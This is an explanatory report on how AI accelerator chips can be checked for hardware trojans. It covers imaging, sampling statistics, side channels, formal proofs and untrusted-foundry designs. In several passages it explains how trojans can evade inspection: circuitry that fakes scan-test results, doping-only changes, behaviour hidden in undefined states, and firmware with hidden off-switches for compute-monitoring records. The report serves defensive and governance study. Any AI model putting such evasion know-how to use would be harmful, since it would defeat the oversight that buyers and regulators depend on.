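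Machine learning has improved how the pictures are read. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted an image model from Meta to trace metal lines, the wiring that a picture taken from the back of the chip doesn't show. They used pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with nodes from 200 nm to 20 nm. They counted only errors that would change the circuit, such as joining two lines, breaking one line in two, or missing a line.

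After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72% on other pictures of those chips, compared with 4.44% for the best earlier method the researchers could reproduce. On the seven chips it had not seen, the rate was 5.53%, compared with 22.25%. A version trained on all 14 chips had an error rate of 0.62%. These results matter because analysts have often had to label pictures by hand and retrain their software for each new chip.

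These error rates are still high for someone trying to rebuild a netlist. Gehrmann and colleagues note that only very few errors are tolerable in that task, since each one adds or removes a connection in the recovered circuit. An inspector with a trusted layout is better off, because many reading errors will show up as mismatches that the inspector can clear by looking again.

Chip owners rarely let researchers publish pictures of their products, so training data is scarce. Some groups therefore generate artificial pictures from chip layouts. As of August 2026, *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) still described chip images as difficult to read accurately because of noise, uneven image quality and complex structures.

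Tests on chips with real trojans are still rare. *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions*, a 2022 paper on chips at 40 nm and below, used a design to which its researchers had added experimental trojans, and reported on work still in progress.

### What the comparison cannot show

The comparison cannot reveal a trojan already in the layout. Puschner and colleagues assume that the layout is sound and that the danger comes from outsourced manufacturing and transport. The method therefore suits a company that designs its own chips and distrusts its foundry. Most buyers of accelerators don't have the layout, and they would have to get it from a company they may also want to check.

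Some changes at the foundry also barely show in ordinary images. Manufacturers dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. In 2013, a research group showed that an attacker could alter a circuit's behavior by changing only the doping, leaving every visible shape as it was. Another group showed in 2014 that suitable electron microscopy reveals these changes. Dorschel and colleagues, who cite both papers, expect uniformly good images of this kind to be expensive and difficult to obtain for a whole die. They recommend such images as an extra check where the stakes justify the expense.

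Dorschel and colleagues also warn that no defense is practical against an attacker with unrestricted control of the factory. They studied a more limited attacker, who can only replace one standard cell with another from the same library. A clean result from their method would rule out many such replacements, but not other changes by the foundry.

### How many chips to destroy

Taking a chip apart makes it unusable, so inspectors open a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest, which go into service unopened. X-ray imaging could leave the chip usable, but at fine enough detail it has so far required a particle accelerator.

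Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips is altered. Each chip picked at random has a probability of 1 − *f* of being sound, so the probability that all *n* chips in a sample are sound is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability of catching at least one altered chip is then

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors need to open 299 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.1% are altered, they need to open about 2,995. As a rule of thumb, they need to open about 3/*f* chips, where *f* is the fraction altered. These numbers are for a stock much larger than the sample. In a small stock, the chance is slightly better.

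Sampling is nearly useless against a single altered chip. If one chip in 100,000 has been altered, opening 1,000 at random has only a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require destroying 95,000. An attacker who wants to spy on one customer might need only one altered chip.

The fraction of chips affected depends on where the attacker made the change. A trojan in the masks ends up in every chip made with them, so opening one of those chips could be enough. Someone who swaps a few chips in transit affects only a tiny fraction. If accelerators cost $30,000 each, destroying 299 of them would cost almost $9 million, not counting microscope time.

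The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered chip when they open one. If they missed half of the altered chips at random, they would need to open 598 chips instead of 299 in the 1% case. But oversights may not be random. A swap of look-alike cells will be equally hard to see in every chip that has it, so opening more chips will not help much.

Vashistha and colleagues overstate what a sample can prove. They suggest opening 80 chips from an order of 1,000, following a standard procedure for industrial quality control. They claim that if all 80 are clean, a buyer can be 95% confident that the other 920 contain no trojan. But the sample would miss every altered chip about 5% of the time if 35 of the 1,000 were altered, and 92% of the time if only one was. Quality control generally deals with accidental defects, where a few remaining bad parts may be acceptable, whereas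 an attacker may need only one altered chip in the right machine.

Proving that two chips are identical would also require opening both, which would leave neither usable. A clean result for one chip therefore supports a conclusion about another only if both were made with the same masks and process and neither has been swapped since. Inspectors cannot confirm either condition from a photograph. The sample must also be random, because a supplier that can choose or predict which chips the inspectors will open can make sure that those are sound.

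Sampling is more promising when a violation requires many chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes sampling chips to check compliance with rules on training large AI models. Under this plan, firmware on each AI chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, or have them brought to a neutral site. They would check the serial numbers, read the records and look for signs of tampering, without destroying the chips.

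The calculation is the same as before, except that *f* becomes the share of chips that took part in the forbidden training, multiplied by the probability that such a chip has recorded a fingerprint. One of Shavit's examples is a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations spread over a year, which would occupy about 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the owner had 100,000 H100s and each recorded a fingerprint every ten days on average, monthly inspections totaling 771 chips a year would have a 90% chance of catching the run. If the owner had 10 million, inspectors would need to check about 77,200 a year. A larger run is easier to catch because it needs more chips.

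Unlike the Bochum comparison, these inspections look for signs of physical tampering. Shavit expects most physical attacks on a chip to leave damage that an inspector could find, especially with tamper-evident packaging. That applies to an owner who tampers with a chip after buying it, but a trojan built in at the factory would leave no such damage. Shavit also acknowledges that a chipmaker working with the owner could write firmware with a hidden way to turn the recording off.

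## Can a chip be checked without destroying it?

Inspectors could check every chip instead of a sample if they could look inside chips without making them unusable. X-rays can now show individual transistors, but only in a tiny area of a chip at a time. Infrared imaging covers a whole chip in minutes but misses fine detail. Electrical tests are also quick, but normal variation between chips can hide a small addition.

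### X-ray pictures without a lens

X-rays travel much farther through a chip than electrons do, so they can show buried layers. But no available lens focuses them sharply enough to show the smallest structures, according to *New X-ray world record* from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research center. Researchers there use ptychography, a technique that replaces the lens with computation.

The method starts by passing a narrow beam of coherent X-rays, whose waves travel in step, through the chip. Every small structure in the beam's path scatters some of the waves. The scattered waves reinforce each other in some directions and cancel out in others, so a detector behind the chip records a pattern of bright and dark patches.

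Finer structures scatter X-rays over wider angles. For a structure of width *d* and a wavelength λ, the angle is roughly λ/*d*. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes early experiments with a wavelength of 0.21 nm and a target resolution of 13 nm, which gives an angle of about 0.016 radians. The detector stood about 7 meters from the sample, so it had to catch X-rays landing about 11 centimeters from the center of the pattern.

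Different structures could produce the same pattern, because the detector records how strong the waves are but not where each one is in its cycle. The researchers therefore move the sample in tiny steps so that neighboring spots overlap. Each part of the chip then contributes to several patterns, and a computer searches for the structure that best fits all of them. The researchers turn the sample and repeat the process from many angles, and software combines the views into a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital CT scan. An inspector can compare that image with the layout.

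### Samples cut out of the chip

The first of the two best-known results, *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits* (*Nature*, 2017), reported a resolution of 14.6 nm. One sample came from a 22 nm Intel processor bought in a shop for about $50. The X-rays could penetrate only about 30 micrometers, so the team removed the packaging and cut out a cylinder 10 micrometers wide. This ruined the processor, although the imaging itself left the cylinder intact.

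The second *Nature* paper, from 2024, reported a resolution of 4 nm on a chip made at the 7 nm node, sharp enough to show individual transistors. A slight wobble in the X-ray beam had blurred earlier images. The team took many short exposures at each spot, sorted them by the beam's position, and added together those that matched. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). The sample was less than 5 micrometers wide, and the researchers had again cut it out of the chip, this time with an ion beam.

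Both experiments used the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron. A synchrotron is a large facility that accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and bends their paths with magnets to produce intense X-rays. Few such facilities exist, and a buyer would have to take the chips to one.

Between the two papers, the same group found a way to avoid cutting the chip. In their method, ptychographic laminography, the chip lies at an angle to the beam, so the X-rays take a short path through it. They rotate the chip about an axis perpendicular to its surface and move it sideways to reach different areas. In 2019 they reported a resolution of 18.9 nm on a 16 nm chip. They also put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer, and the mismatch with the X-ray image was obvious. Since they knew what they had changed, this was an easier test than the blind search in Bochum.

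Laminography still needs some preparation, starting with removing the package. Levi and Aeppli also say that too much X-ray exposure can deform a chip, so a buyer would want evidence that an inspected chip remains reliable. *BeST* (November 2026) describes ptychography of a 40 nm microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg, but the researchers still had to expose the silicon and thin it from the back first.

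*Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits Using a Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2024) describes an X-ray instrument that NIST built to fit in an ordinary laboratory. An electron beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample and produces X-rays within micrometers of the circuit. Because the source is so close, the X-rays spread out on their way to the detector and cast a greatly magnified shadow of the circuit. The first version could show wiring 160 nm wide in six layers of a chip made with a 130 nm process.

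*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new detector cut the imaging time for the same region from about 240 hours to just over 10. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, and the team calculated that two hours would have given comparable image quality. They had first thinned the chip until only six circuit layers and a few micrometers of silicon remained. The instrument leaves this prepared sample intact, but the chip could not go back into service.

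### Scaling up to an accelerator

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) says that no non-destructive method can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip. The 2024 experiment had already shown that X-rays can resolve transistors at an advanced node. Whether they can image a whole chip depends mostly on how long the scan would take. The last column below shows how long one instrument would need to scan an 800 mm² accelerator die at the same rate.

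| Experiment | Node | Resolution | Area scanned | Time | Time for 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminography, overview | 16 nm | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | about 30 years |
| Laminography, detail | 16 nm | 19 nm | 40 µm wide | 60 hours | about 3,400 years |
| Ptychography, 2024 | 7 nm | 4 nm | under 5 µm wide | 40 hours | over 180,000 years |
| NIST instrument, 2026 | 130 nm | 75–80 nm | about 25 × 10 µm | just over 10 hours | about 3,700 years |

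These times will fall. Physics Today reported that an upgrade of the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, but a whole die would still take more than 4,600 years. Levi and Aeppli hoped that better X-ray sources and optics would one day deliver 10,000 times as many X-rays. Even then, they expected that scanning one square centimeter in under 30 hours would give a resolution of only 250 nm, far too coarse to show a transistor.

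The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, set a tougher target in its RAVEN program. It wanted a tool that could image every layer of one square centimeter of a 10 nm chip in under 25 days. Imaging that area at the rate of the detailed laminography scan would take about 430 years.

Levi was more optimistic in USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), where he said that after a few upgrades there would be "no real barrier" to offering even sharper imaging of chips as a service. A year later he co-authored a more cautious paper, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), which reports that X-rays can image intact dies but are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. The researchers propose to speed up the scans by using the regular, layered way factories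 build chips.

The Oxford claim still holds for a complete accelerator, but it is too strong for a small part of one, because laminography can already examine a chosen block without cutting it out. At a resolution of 19 nm, though, the image would show a recent chip's wiring better than its transistors.

### Infrared light through the back

Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nm or more. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, uses this to photograph finished chips from behind, a method he introduced as IRIS (Infra-Red, In Situ) (Huang, 2023). It needs only an infrared lamp and a slightly modified digital camera, and the chip can stay on its circuit board. *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on Huang's blog bunnie studios, reports that an automated version now photographs a whole chip in minutes.

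The long wavelength limits the detail to about a micrometer. On a 130 nm chip, this is enough to make out individual logic gates and perhaps to count them all. On a 22 nm chip, a gate can be only a few pixels wide. Huang estimates that an inspector could still rule out the presence of more than a couple dozen extra flip-flops, which each store one bit. The back of that chip was unpolished, and a mirror finish would have given a clearer picture. At any feature size, the method shows the transistors and the lowest metal layer but little of the wiring above them. An inspector could miss a rerouted wire or a change in doping, and Huang says ptychography would miss the doping change too.

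Infrared imaging is most useful for detecting additions that take up space. A designer could hide a few kilobytes of memory in a chip that responds only to a secret sequence of inputs, so software would never find it. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunnie studios, 2026), Huang compares infrared pictures of a 22 nm chip, the Baochip-1x, with its published source code. Single memory cells are too small to see, but the pictures show each block of memory and the number of columns in it, so an extra block would be obvious. Huang concludes that an attacker could hide at most a few dozen bytes from such an inspection.

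The hardest case to detect is an extra row inside an existing memory block. Someone at the factory who could customize the memory might make the row small enough to miss, and Huang calls the chance of detecting it a coin toss. These estimates come from reasoning about how memory blocks work, since the Baochip had no hidden memory to find.

The chip's maker has to make this kind of inspection possible. The back of the silicon must face outward with no opaque package over it, and it should preferably have a mirror finish. The inspector also needs the design files or a trusted reference picture. The Baochip's makers packaged it with infrared inspection in mind and released part of its source code. Huang mainly wants to check small security chips that store secret keys, and such chips do not need the newest manufacturing processes.

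An AI accelerator is much less suitable for infrared inspection. Its gates are far smaller, and Huang expects that at the most advanced nodes a trojan might have to contain hundreds of gates for infrared to reveal it reliably. Technicians would also have to remove the heat sink, and in a stack of memory dies they could see only the outermost one clearly.

Chipmakers are starting to put the wires that deliver power on the back of the chip, where they will block the view completely. *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* (2025) reports that light-based methods for finding faults no longer work on TSMC's A16 process for this reason. Researchers from Nvidia and the X-ray equipment maker Sigray, quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, also describe these layers as opaque to near-infrared light. Both groups were looking for manufacturing defects, but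 the metal would also block an inspector's camera.

### Electrical tests

Manufacturers test nearly every chip electrically before shipping it. Many tests use a scan chain, an extra path that links the chip's storage elements. A tester loads a pattern of bits, lets the logic gates act on it, and compares the result with the expected one. This works well for accidental faults but is weak against deliberate changes, because a trojan can include circuitry that detects the test and outputs the expected results until it ends.

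That deception takes extra gates, which infrared inspection could reveal. Huang therefore proposes combining infrared imaging with the scan chain test. The scan chain checks the small-scale logic and wiring that infrared cannot resolve, while the infrared image limits how much room there is for circuits that fake the test results. A harder test takes a larger circuit to fake, and a larger circuit is easier to see. The result is still probabilistic. Chipmakers would also have to share their test patterns, which they normally keep secret, and leave the test access open until the buyer had used it.

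### Fingerprints in power, timing and emissions

Inspectors can also measure a chip from outside while it works. Extra circuitry draws some power, can slow signals on the wires it connects to, and gives off its own electromagnetic radiation. Inspectors compare these measurements, called side channels, with those of a golden reference chip or with the average of many chips of the same type.

Even untampered chips differ from one another. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, explains that factories cannot make two transistors exactly alike, so the same voltage produces slightly different responses in each. These differences are distinctive enough that designers use them to identify individual chips, but they are also background noise that makes a trojan harder to detect.

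Suppose that the power draw of sound chips follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a trojan adds Δ. If the inspector sets the alarm level so that 5% of sound chips trigger it, the probability of catching an altered chip is

1 − Φ(1.645 − Δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A trojan that adds three standard deviations sets off the alarm 91% of the time. One that adds a single standard deviation does so 26% of the time. If it adds only a hundredth of a standard deviation, the figure is 5.1%, hardly more than for a sound chip.

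Repeating the measurement averages out errors in the instrument but leaves each chip's own deviation unchanged. Averaging over many chips could reveal a small shift if all of them contained the trojan, but the inspector would need another group known to be sound for comparison, because chips that all have the same trojan will look consistent with one another.

Trojans are harder to detect from power readings in larger chips. A trojan of a thousand transistors would be a tiny fraction of an accelerator with tens of billions, and it uses even less power until it is triggered. Huang judges that even several kilobytes of hidden memory in the much smaller Baochip would change its power draw by no more than normal manufacturing differences do. Temperature and age also affect the readings.

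Electrical measurements are better at finding cruder substitutions. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that measurements of recycled, relabeled and counterfeit parts can fall outside the normal range for their type. The test leaves the chip usable and does not require its layout, so a buyer could screen a whole shipment and send suspicious chips for closer inspection.

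Some researchers are trying to check chips without a reference chip. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a method that records a chip's electromagnetic emissions and uses statistics to check whether they fall into separate groups, as they might if a hidden circuit, or trojan, switched on partway through. In tests on circuits for AES-128, a standard form of encryption, with four different trojans, the emissions with an active trojan were clearly distinct from those without one.

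An accelerator is far larger than an encryption circuit, so much more activity would compete with the trojan's signal. The experiment also compared trojan-free circuits with circuits whose trojans were already active. An inspector would have to record the chip while its trojan was active, without knowing which rare input would trigger it.

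## Can a design be proved free of hidden functions before it is made?

Most inspections of a finished chip depend on a reference that might itself contain a trojan. Researchers can also use mathematical proof to check a design before it is manufactured. They have proved that some small processor designs do only what a written specification allows, but an AI accelerator is far larger than any of these.

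Engineers call a design correct by construction if they start from a precise specification and prove or check that each later form of the design follows from it. The specification has to be in a mathematical language, because a proof cannot start from an ambiguous English sentence. At each step, the engineers usually prove refinement, which means that the new form can do only what the earlier form allows. If such proofs cover every step from the specification to the layout, the layout cannot do anything at its specified inputs and outputs that the specification forbids. That would answer "Does it do anything else?" for every input, including those nobody would think to test.

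### Comparing two forms of a design

The most widely used step is equivalence checking, which proves that two forms of a design, such as the RTL and the netlist, behave identically. A tiny example is a circuit with three one-bit inputs, *s*, *a* and *b*. It should output *a* when *s* is 1 and *b* when *s* is 0. An engineer might write it as

(*s* AND *a*) OR ((NOT *s*) AND *b*).

The software that turns RTL into gates might produce this instead:

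*b* XOR (*s* AND (*a* XOR *b*)),

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. When *s* is 0, the first circuit reduces to *b*, and the second to *b* XOR 0, which is also *b*. When *s* is 1, the first reduces to *a*. The second becomes *b* XOR (*a* XOR *b*), where the two *b*s cancel and leave *a*. Since *s* has no other values, the circuits agree for every input.

With eight possible inputs, testing them all would have been just as quick. But if *a* and *b* were 64-bit numbers, there would be 2<sup>129</sup> possible inputs, and the same two cases would still be enough, because every bit goes through the same steps.

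An equivalence checker automates this kind of reasoning. It gives both circuits the same inputs, combines their outputs with an XOR, and uses a program called a SAT solver to look for an input that makes the result 1, which would mean the circuits differ. The solver either returns such an input or proves that none exists. If someone altered the gates so that the output was wrong for one secret 64-bit value of *a*, a random test would have a one in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of hitting that value, but the solver could not prove the circuits equivalent.

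Real chips also store data from one clock cycle to the next. The checker typically pairs the storage elements in the two forms. It then proves that if each pair holds the same data at the start of a cycle, the outputs match and each pair still holds the same data at the end. If the pairs also hold the same data when the chip starts, the two forms produce the same outputs on every cycle, for any sequence of inputs.

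Sisejkovic and colleagues surveyed which forms the available tools could compare as of January 2023.

| Forms compared | Commercial tools | Open-source tools |
|---|---|---|
| Specification diagrams and RTL | No, only research papers | No |
| C-like model of the system and RTL | Yes | No |
| RTL and netlist | Yes | Yes |
| Netlist and layout | Yes | No |
| Layout and finished chip | Only after reverse engineering | Only after reverse engineering |

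These tools can detect changes that a dishonest external design house makes to the netlist or the layout, but not a trojan that is already in the RTL.

A changed design can also pass the check if the RTL leaves some behavior undefined. For example, a controller with three states needs two bits to store them, but two bits can hold four values. If the RTL does not define what happens at the fourth value, the checker may accept any behavior there. Sisejkovic and colleagues warn that an attacker could hide a malicious function in such a gap. Designers can prevent this by defining the behavior for every possible internal state.

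### Proving what a design never does

Without a complete specification, engineers can still prove individual properties of the RTL. They write each property as an assertion, a statement that must always hold, such as "the debug port never opens while the chip is locked." A program called a model checker tries to prove it for all inputs. According to CCC and SRC, chip companies were already doing this in 2013, for example to prove that components could not block each other forever or that floating-point addition followed the industry standard.

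Many of these proofs are bounded, meaning they cover only a certain number of clock cycles after the chip starts. A proof for 100 cycles does not rule out a trojan that counts to a million before acting. An unbounded proof normally uses induction. The engineer shows that the property holds at the start, and that if it holds in one cycle, it holds in the next. The second step often fails because the model checker also checks internal states that the chip could never reach. Engineers then have to find and prove extra assertions that exclude those states, which takes skill and time.

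Information-flow checks deal with leaks. If *p* stands for the public inputs and *k* for a secret key, the output reveals nothing about the key when

output(*p*, *k*) = output(*p*, *k*′)

for every *p* and every pair of keys *k* and *k*′. A tool can check this by comparing two copies of the circuit that differ only in the key. The same approach can show that untrusted data never changes a protected value. But an encryption circuit's output is supposed to depend on the key, so the engineer has to make an exception for it, and a trojan could send the key out through that exception.

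Sisejkovic and colleagues suggest proving such properties again at each later stage to show that they still hold. They found no information-flow methods for forms of the design below the netlist. They also consider sabotage harder to rule out than leaks, because there are many ways to make a system fail. To exclude them all, an engineer would have to specify the correct behavior in every state, which amounts to writing a complete specification.

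### Hardware languages with proofs

Researchers at MIT have built the languages Kami (2017) and Kôika (2020) for writing a design and its proof together. Both work inside Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step.

In Kami, a designer describes hardware as a set of rules, each of which reads and changes some of the stored data. The designer can write both a simple specification and a fast implementation this way, then prove that the implementation refines the specification. The MIT team did this for multicore processors that use the basic instructions of RISC-V, an open instruction standard. In the specification, the cores took turns using one shared memory. The implementation added pipelining, which lets each core work on several instructions at once, and caches, which keep local copies of data.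 The proof covers any number of cores, and the team ran the design on an FPGA.

Kami originally relied on an existing compiler to turn the rules into circuits, and the proof did not cover that compiler. Kôika's compiler is proved to produce circuits that behave as the rules require. Ordinary chip-design software still has to turn those circuits into a layout, so engineers need equivalence checks for the remaining steps.

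In 2021, another MIT-led team extended a Kami proof to include software. The team built a network-controlled light switch and proved that the processor, compiler, driver and application together switched the light only as specified. This is about as close as anyone has come to proving that a complete device has no extra functions, but the device was very simple.

### From small processors to accelerators

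Companies have used proofs on much more complex products, but only for parts of them. In 2009, Intel engineers reported that proof had replaced most conventional testing of the Core i7's execution unit, the part that carries out the chip's calculations. Equivalence checking works on whole commercial chips because the two forms of the design being compared are so similar that the tool can split the problem into many small ones. Proving that the RTL implements a specification is much harder, since the two may have little structure in common.

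Ibex, a small RISC-V core that researchers have studied with formal methods, has tens of thousands of gates, or fewer than 400,000 transistors at four per gate. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, more than 200,000 times as many.

Transistor counts exaggerate the difficulty, though, because an accelerator contains many copies of the same parts. An H100 has 132 active copies of its main processing unit, and a proof about one would apply to all of them if they share the same RTL. A proof can also cover the connections between copies, as Kami's proof for any number of cores shows. The hard parts would be the processing unit, the memory system, the links to other chips and the many small controllers that manage power and startup. Someone would also have to write a complete specification, and only the chip's designer has the information to do that.

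### Proofs written by AI

The labor of writing proofs was a major reason to limit them to small or critical circuits, and AI is rapidly reducing that labor. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents based on Claude and Codex wrote most of the proof for a multicore processor that can execute instructions out of order, as fast modern processors do. Rocq checked the proof. The researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand and had to approve any change to the agreed design or specification.

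*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher, using consumer AI subscriptions, directed a group of agents that produced application code, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor in five weeks. The processor then went to a shared manufacturing run. No human wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs. The Lean 4 proof assistant's kernel checked the mathematics, and a SAT solver checked equivalence at the last step before manufacturing.

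The kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so neither project needs to trust its AI agents to reason correctly. But people still have to check that the theorem is the right one. In the multiprocessor project, an agent had to add instructions that read and write memory in a single step. Its first version of the specification required each such write to appear after the core's earlier writes, but the hardware could make it visible sooner. The agent changed the specification to allow this, which was reasonable because RISC-V's memory rules permit that reordering. In another case, the same kind of change could make the specification permit a flaw or a trojan.

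Other tools are meant to help engineers with the proofs they already attempt. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026) uses AI agents to find the extra assertions needed for proofs by induction, and *CircuitProver* (2026) combines agents with a library of reusable circuit proofs in Lean 4.

Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, built an agent that writes the assertions. They found that earlier AI-written assertions often referred to the wrong signals or left out timing requirements. Their agent searches the design for context, then tries to prove each assertion with a commercial tool and revises it over up to three rounds. This could help find accidental errors, but it is riskier as a defense against trojans, because if an agent revises an assertion until the existing RTL satisfies it, the assertion may describe what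 the trojan does.

Standards still lag behind this work. NIST's September 2026 report on its January workshop lists five priority areas, one of which includes formal methods, AI-assisted analysis and fuzzing (feeding a system large numbers of unusual inputs). The participants wanted verification that works at scale and continues throughout a chip's life.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

The root of trust is a good candidate for proof because it is small and the rest of the chip's security depends on it. Two projects have published root-of-trust designs.

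Google and several partners launched OpenTitan in 2019, and the British nonprofit lowRISC manages it. The project publishes the RTL, firmware, documentation and tests for a complete security chip with an Ibex core. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton announced in 2024 that it was developing an OpenTitan chip for Chromebooks, and production began in early 2025. A manufactured chip still contains some closed parts, such as analog circuits and memory blocks specific to the factory.

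OpenTitan's engineers rely mainly on simulation and use property proofs for selected blocks, including the interrupt controller and the circuit that connects internal signals to the chip's pins. Researchers from Oxford and elsewhere have also checked CHERIoT-Ibex, a variant of OpenTitan's processor core with added memory protection, against a formal specification of its instruction set. They proved that the core's exchanges with memory match that specification. This is a strong result for a processor core, but it does not cover the rest of an OpenTitan chip.

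Caliptra is more directly relevant to AI accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 as a root of trust to build into data center processors and accelerators, and version 1.0 followed in 2024. Its public files include formal properties that the German company Lubis EDA wrote for several encryption blocks. Caliptra is built into a larger chip, so a buyer has to learn from each manufacturer which products contain it, in what version and with what changes. It helps to control what the chip runs and to sign its attestations, but the rest of the accelerator's design remains closed, so even a complete proof of Caliptra would leave most of the chip unexamined.

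Publishing a design lets outsiders look for trojans in it and repeat any proofs. Bellemare separates the assumption that a chip's design is secure from the assumption that the factory followed that design, and publication helps mainly with the first. Publication also makes a finished chip easier to reverse engineer, as Sisejkovic and colleagues point out, because analysts can match the parts they recover against a known design.

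### What lies outside the proof

A proof is only as reliable as the specification it checks the design against. CCC and SRC note that some companies write specifications as programs that can run, which makes them less ambiguous than English, but these programs can also contain errors. Most specifications also leave out side channels such as power draw. A proof about hardware doesn't cover the firmware unless someone includes it, as the MIT team did with the software for its light switch.

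Relying on a proof also means trusting the tools used to produce and check it. A proof assistant's kernel is small enough for experts to examine, and independent programs can recheck the results of many SAT solvers. Commercial equivalence checkers are large, closed products from a few companies, and Sisejkovic and colleagues call for open-source alternatives. The NSA's level 3 guide for FPGAs describes a partial substitute for examining the software itself. Engineers obtain the design software from two different distributors, install it on two computers and check that both produce the same file from the same source code. This would expose a copy altered on its way to the customer, but not a trojan that the software's maker had put into every copy.

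Machine-checked proofs have an advantage for rival states, because a Verifier can run the checker on its own computer without trusting whoever wrote the proof. But the Verifier would need the complete design, which chip companies guard closely.

A proof about a design does not show that the factory made that design. To extend the proof to a physical chip, inspectors would have to recover the circuit from the silicon without errors, and matching a scanned chip to its source code is still an open research problem. Sisejkovic and colleagues estimated that end-to-end equivalence checking would take 40 person-years of research, plus 75 for the automatic, non-destructive reverse engineering it needs. They considered both goals long-term and high-risk.

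### Reviewing bought-in blocks

Designers often cannot get a formal proof for a block they buy from another company, so the NSA has people review it instead. It published three review procedures, one for each level of assurance, between December 2022 and June 2023. HSToday's *NSA Releases Series on Protecting DoD Microelectronics from Adversary Influence* describes the level 1 procedure as an engineering review to detect trojans in blocks used in FPGA designs. The NSA summary quoted in Roza's *NSA DoD Microelectronics* (2023) defines a third-party block as any function whose development the designer does not control. A free, open-source block would count too, because ownership does not matter.

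At level 3, the NSA tells programs to accept a block only as readable source code that is neither encrypted nor deliberately obscured. The vendor must digitally sign the delivery. The program compares the block's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the files, with the one the vendor signed, and stores both so it can check for later changes. Two people with security clearances then examine the code for malicious functions. If the Joint Federated Assurance Center has already reviewed the complete block, the program can rely on that review.

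The same guide has rules for code that the program's own engineers write. Every function must trace to an approved requirement, and reviewers reject any that doesn't, even if a developer added it for possible later use. Someone other than the author reviews the code in small pieces. The team records which code its tests never exercised and explains why, since a trojan's trigger would probably be in that code. The guide also calls for equivalence checking, as far as the tools allow, between the source code and the file that configures the FPGA.

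These rules make tampering harder, but they depend on people noticing something wrong. Two reviewers can miss a trojan disguised as ordinary code, and the level 3 guide assumes that some cleared employees may be working for the attacker. The source-code requirement also rules out any vendor that sells its block only as gates or finished geometry.

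## Can a chip be relied on if its factory is not trusted?

A proof that a design is correct does not show that the foundry manufactured it faithfully. Several published methods are meant to limit what a dishonest foundry can achieve, so that the buyer does not have to find the trojan. In the most ambitious, the chip proves that each result is correct as it runs. Others hide part of the design from the foundry, leave no room on the chip for extra circuits, or compare chips from different suppliers. All of them assume that the design itself contains no trojan.

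### A fast chip checked by a slow one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers a government or company whose only trusted foundry is an old one. Making the whole chip there would be safe but very inefficient, because a chip's area grows with the square of its smallest feature's size and its energy use with the cube. India's own foundry, at 800 nm, was 25 years behind the leaders, and its chips were 10<sup>8</sup> times worse when measured by area multiplied by energy.

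The researchers instead pair two chips. An advanced, untrusted foundry makes a fast chip that performs the computation and produces a proof of each result. The trusted foundry makes a slower chip, the checker, which accepts a result only if its proof holds. (Cryptographers call the fast chip the prover and the checker the verifier, but neither term refers to a state here.) The checker will almost certainly reject any wrong result, no matter how the untrusted foundry altered the fast chip or what triggers the change.

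The pair is worth building only if it costs less than a single chip from the trusted foundry that does the whole computation. The checker therefore has to do less work than the computation requires. The fast chip does much more than the computation requires, but its technology is so efficient that the extra work may hardly matter.

### Why checking can be cheaper than recomputing

The method applies to computations written as layers of additions and multiplications, in which every number is a remainder after division by a large prime *p*. Its core is the sumcheck protocol, which confirms a long sum in a few rounds. Suppose the fast chip must add up the values of

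*h*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*

where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 4, 3 and 7, and their total is 15.

1. The fast chip sends the total and a formula that leaves *x* open but already adds up both values of *y*: *h*(*z*, 0) + *h*(*z*, 1) = 5 + 5*z*. The checker tries *z* = 0 and *z* = 1, gets 5 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 15.
2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 4, for which the formula gives 25. The fast chip sends *h*(4, *z*) = 9 + 7*z*. The checker gets 9 and 16, which add up to 25.
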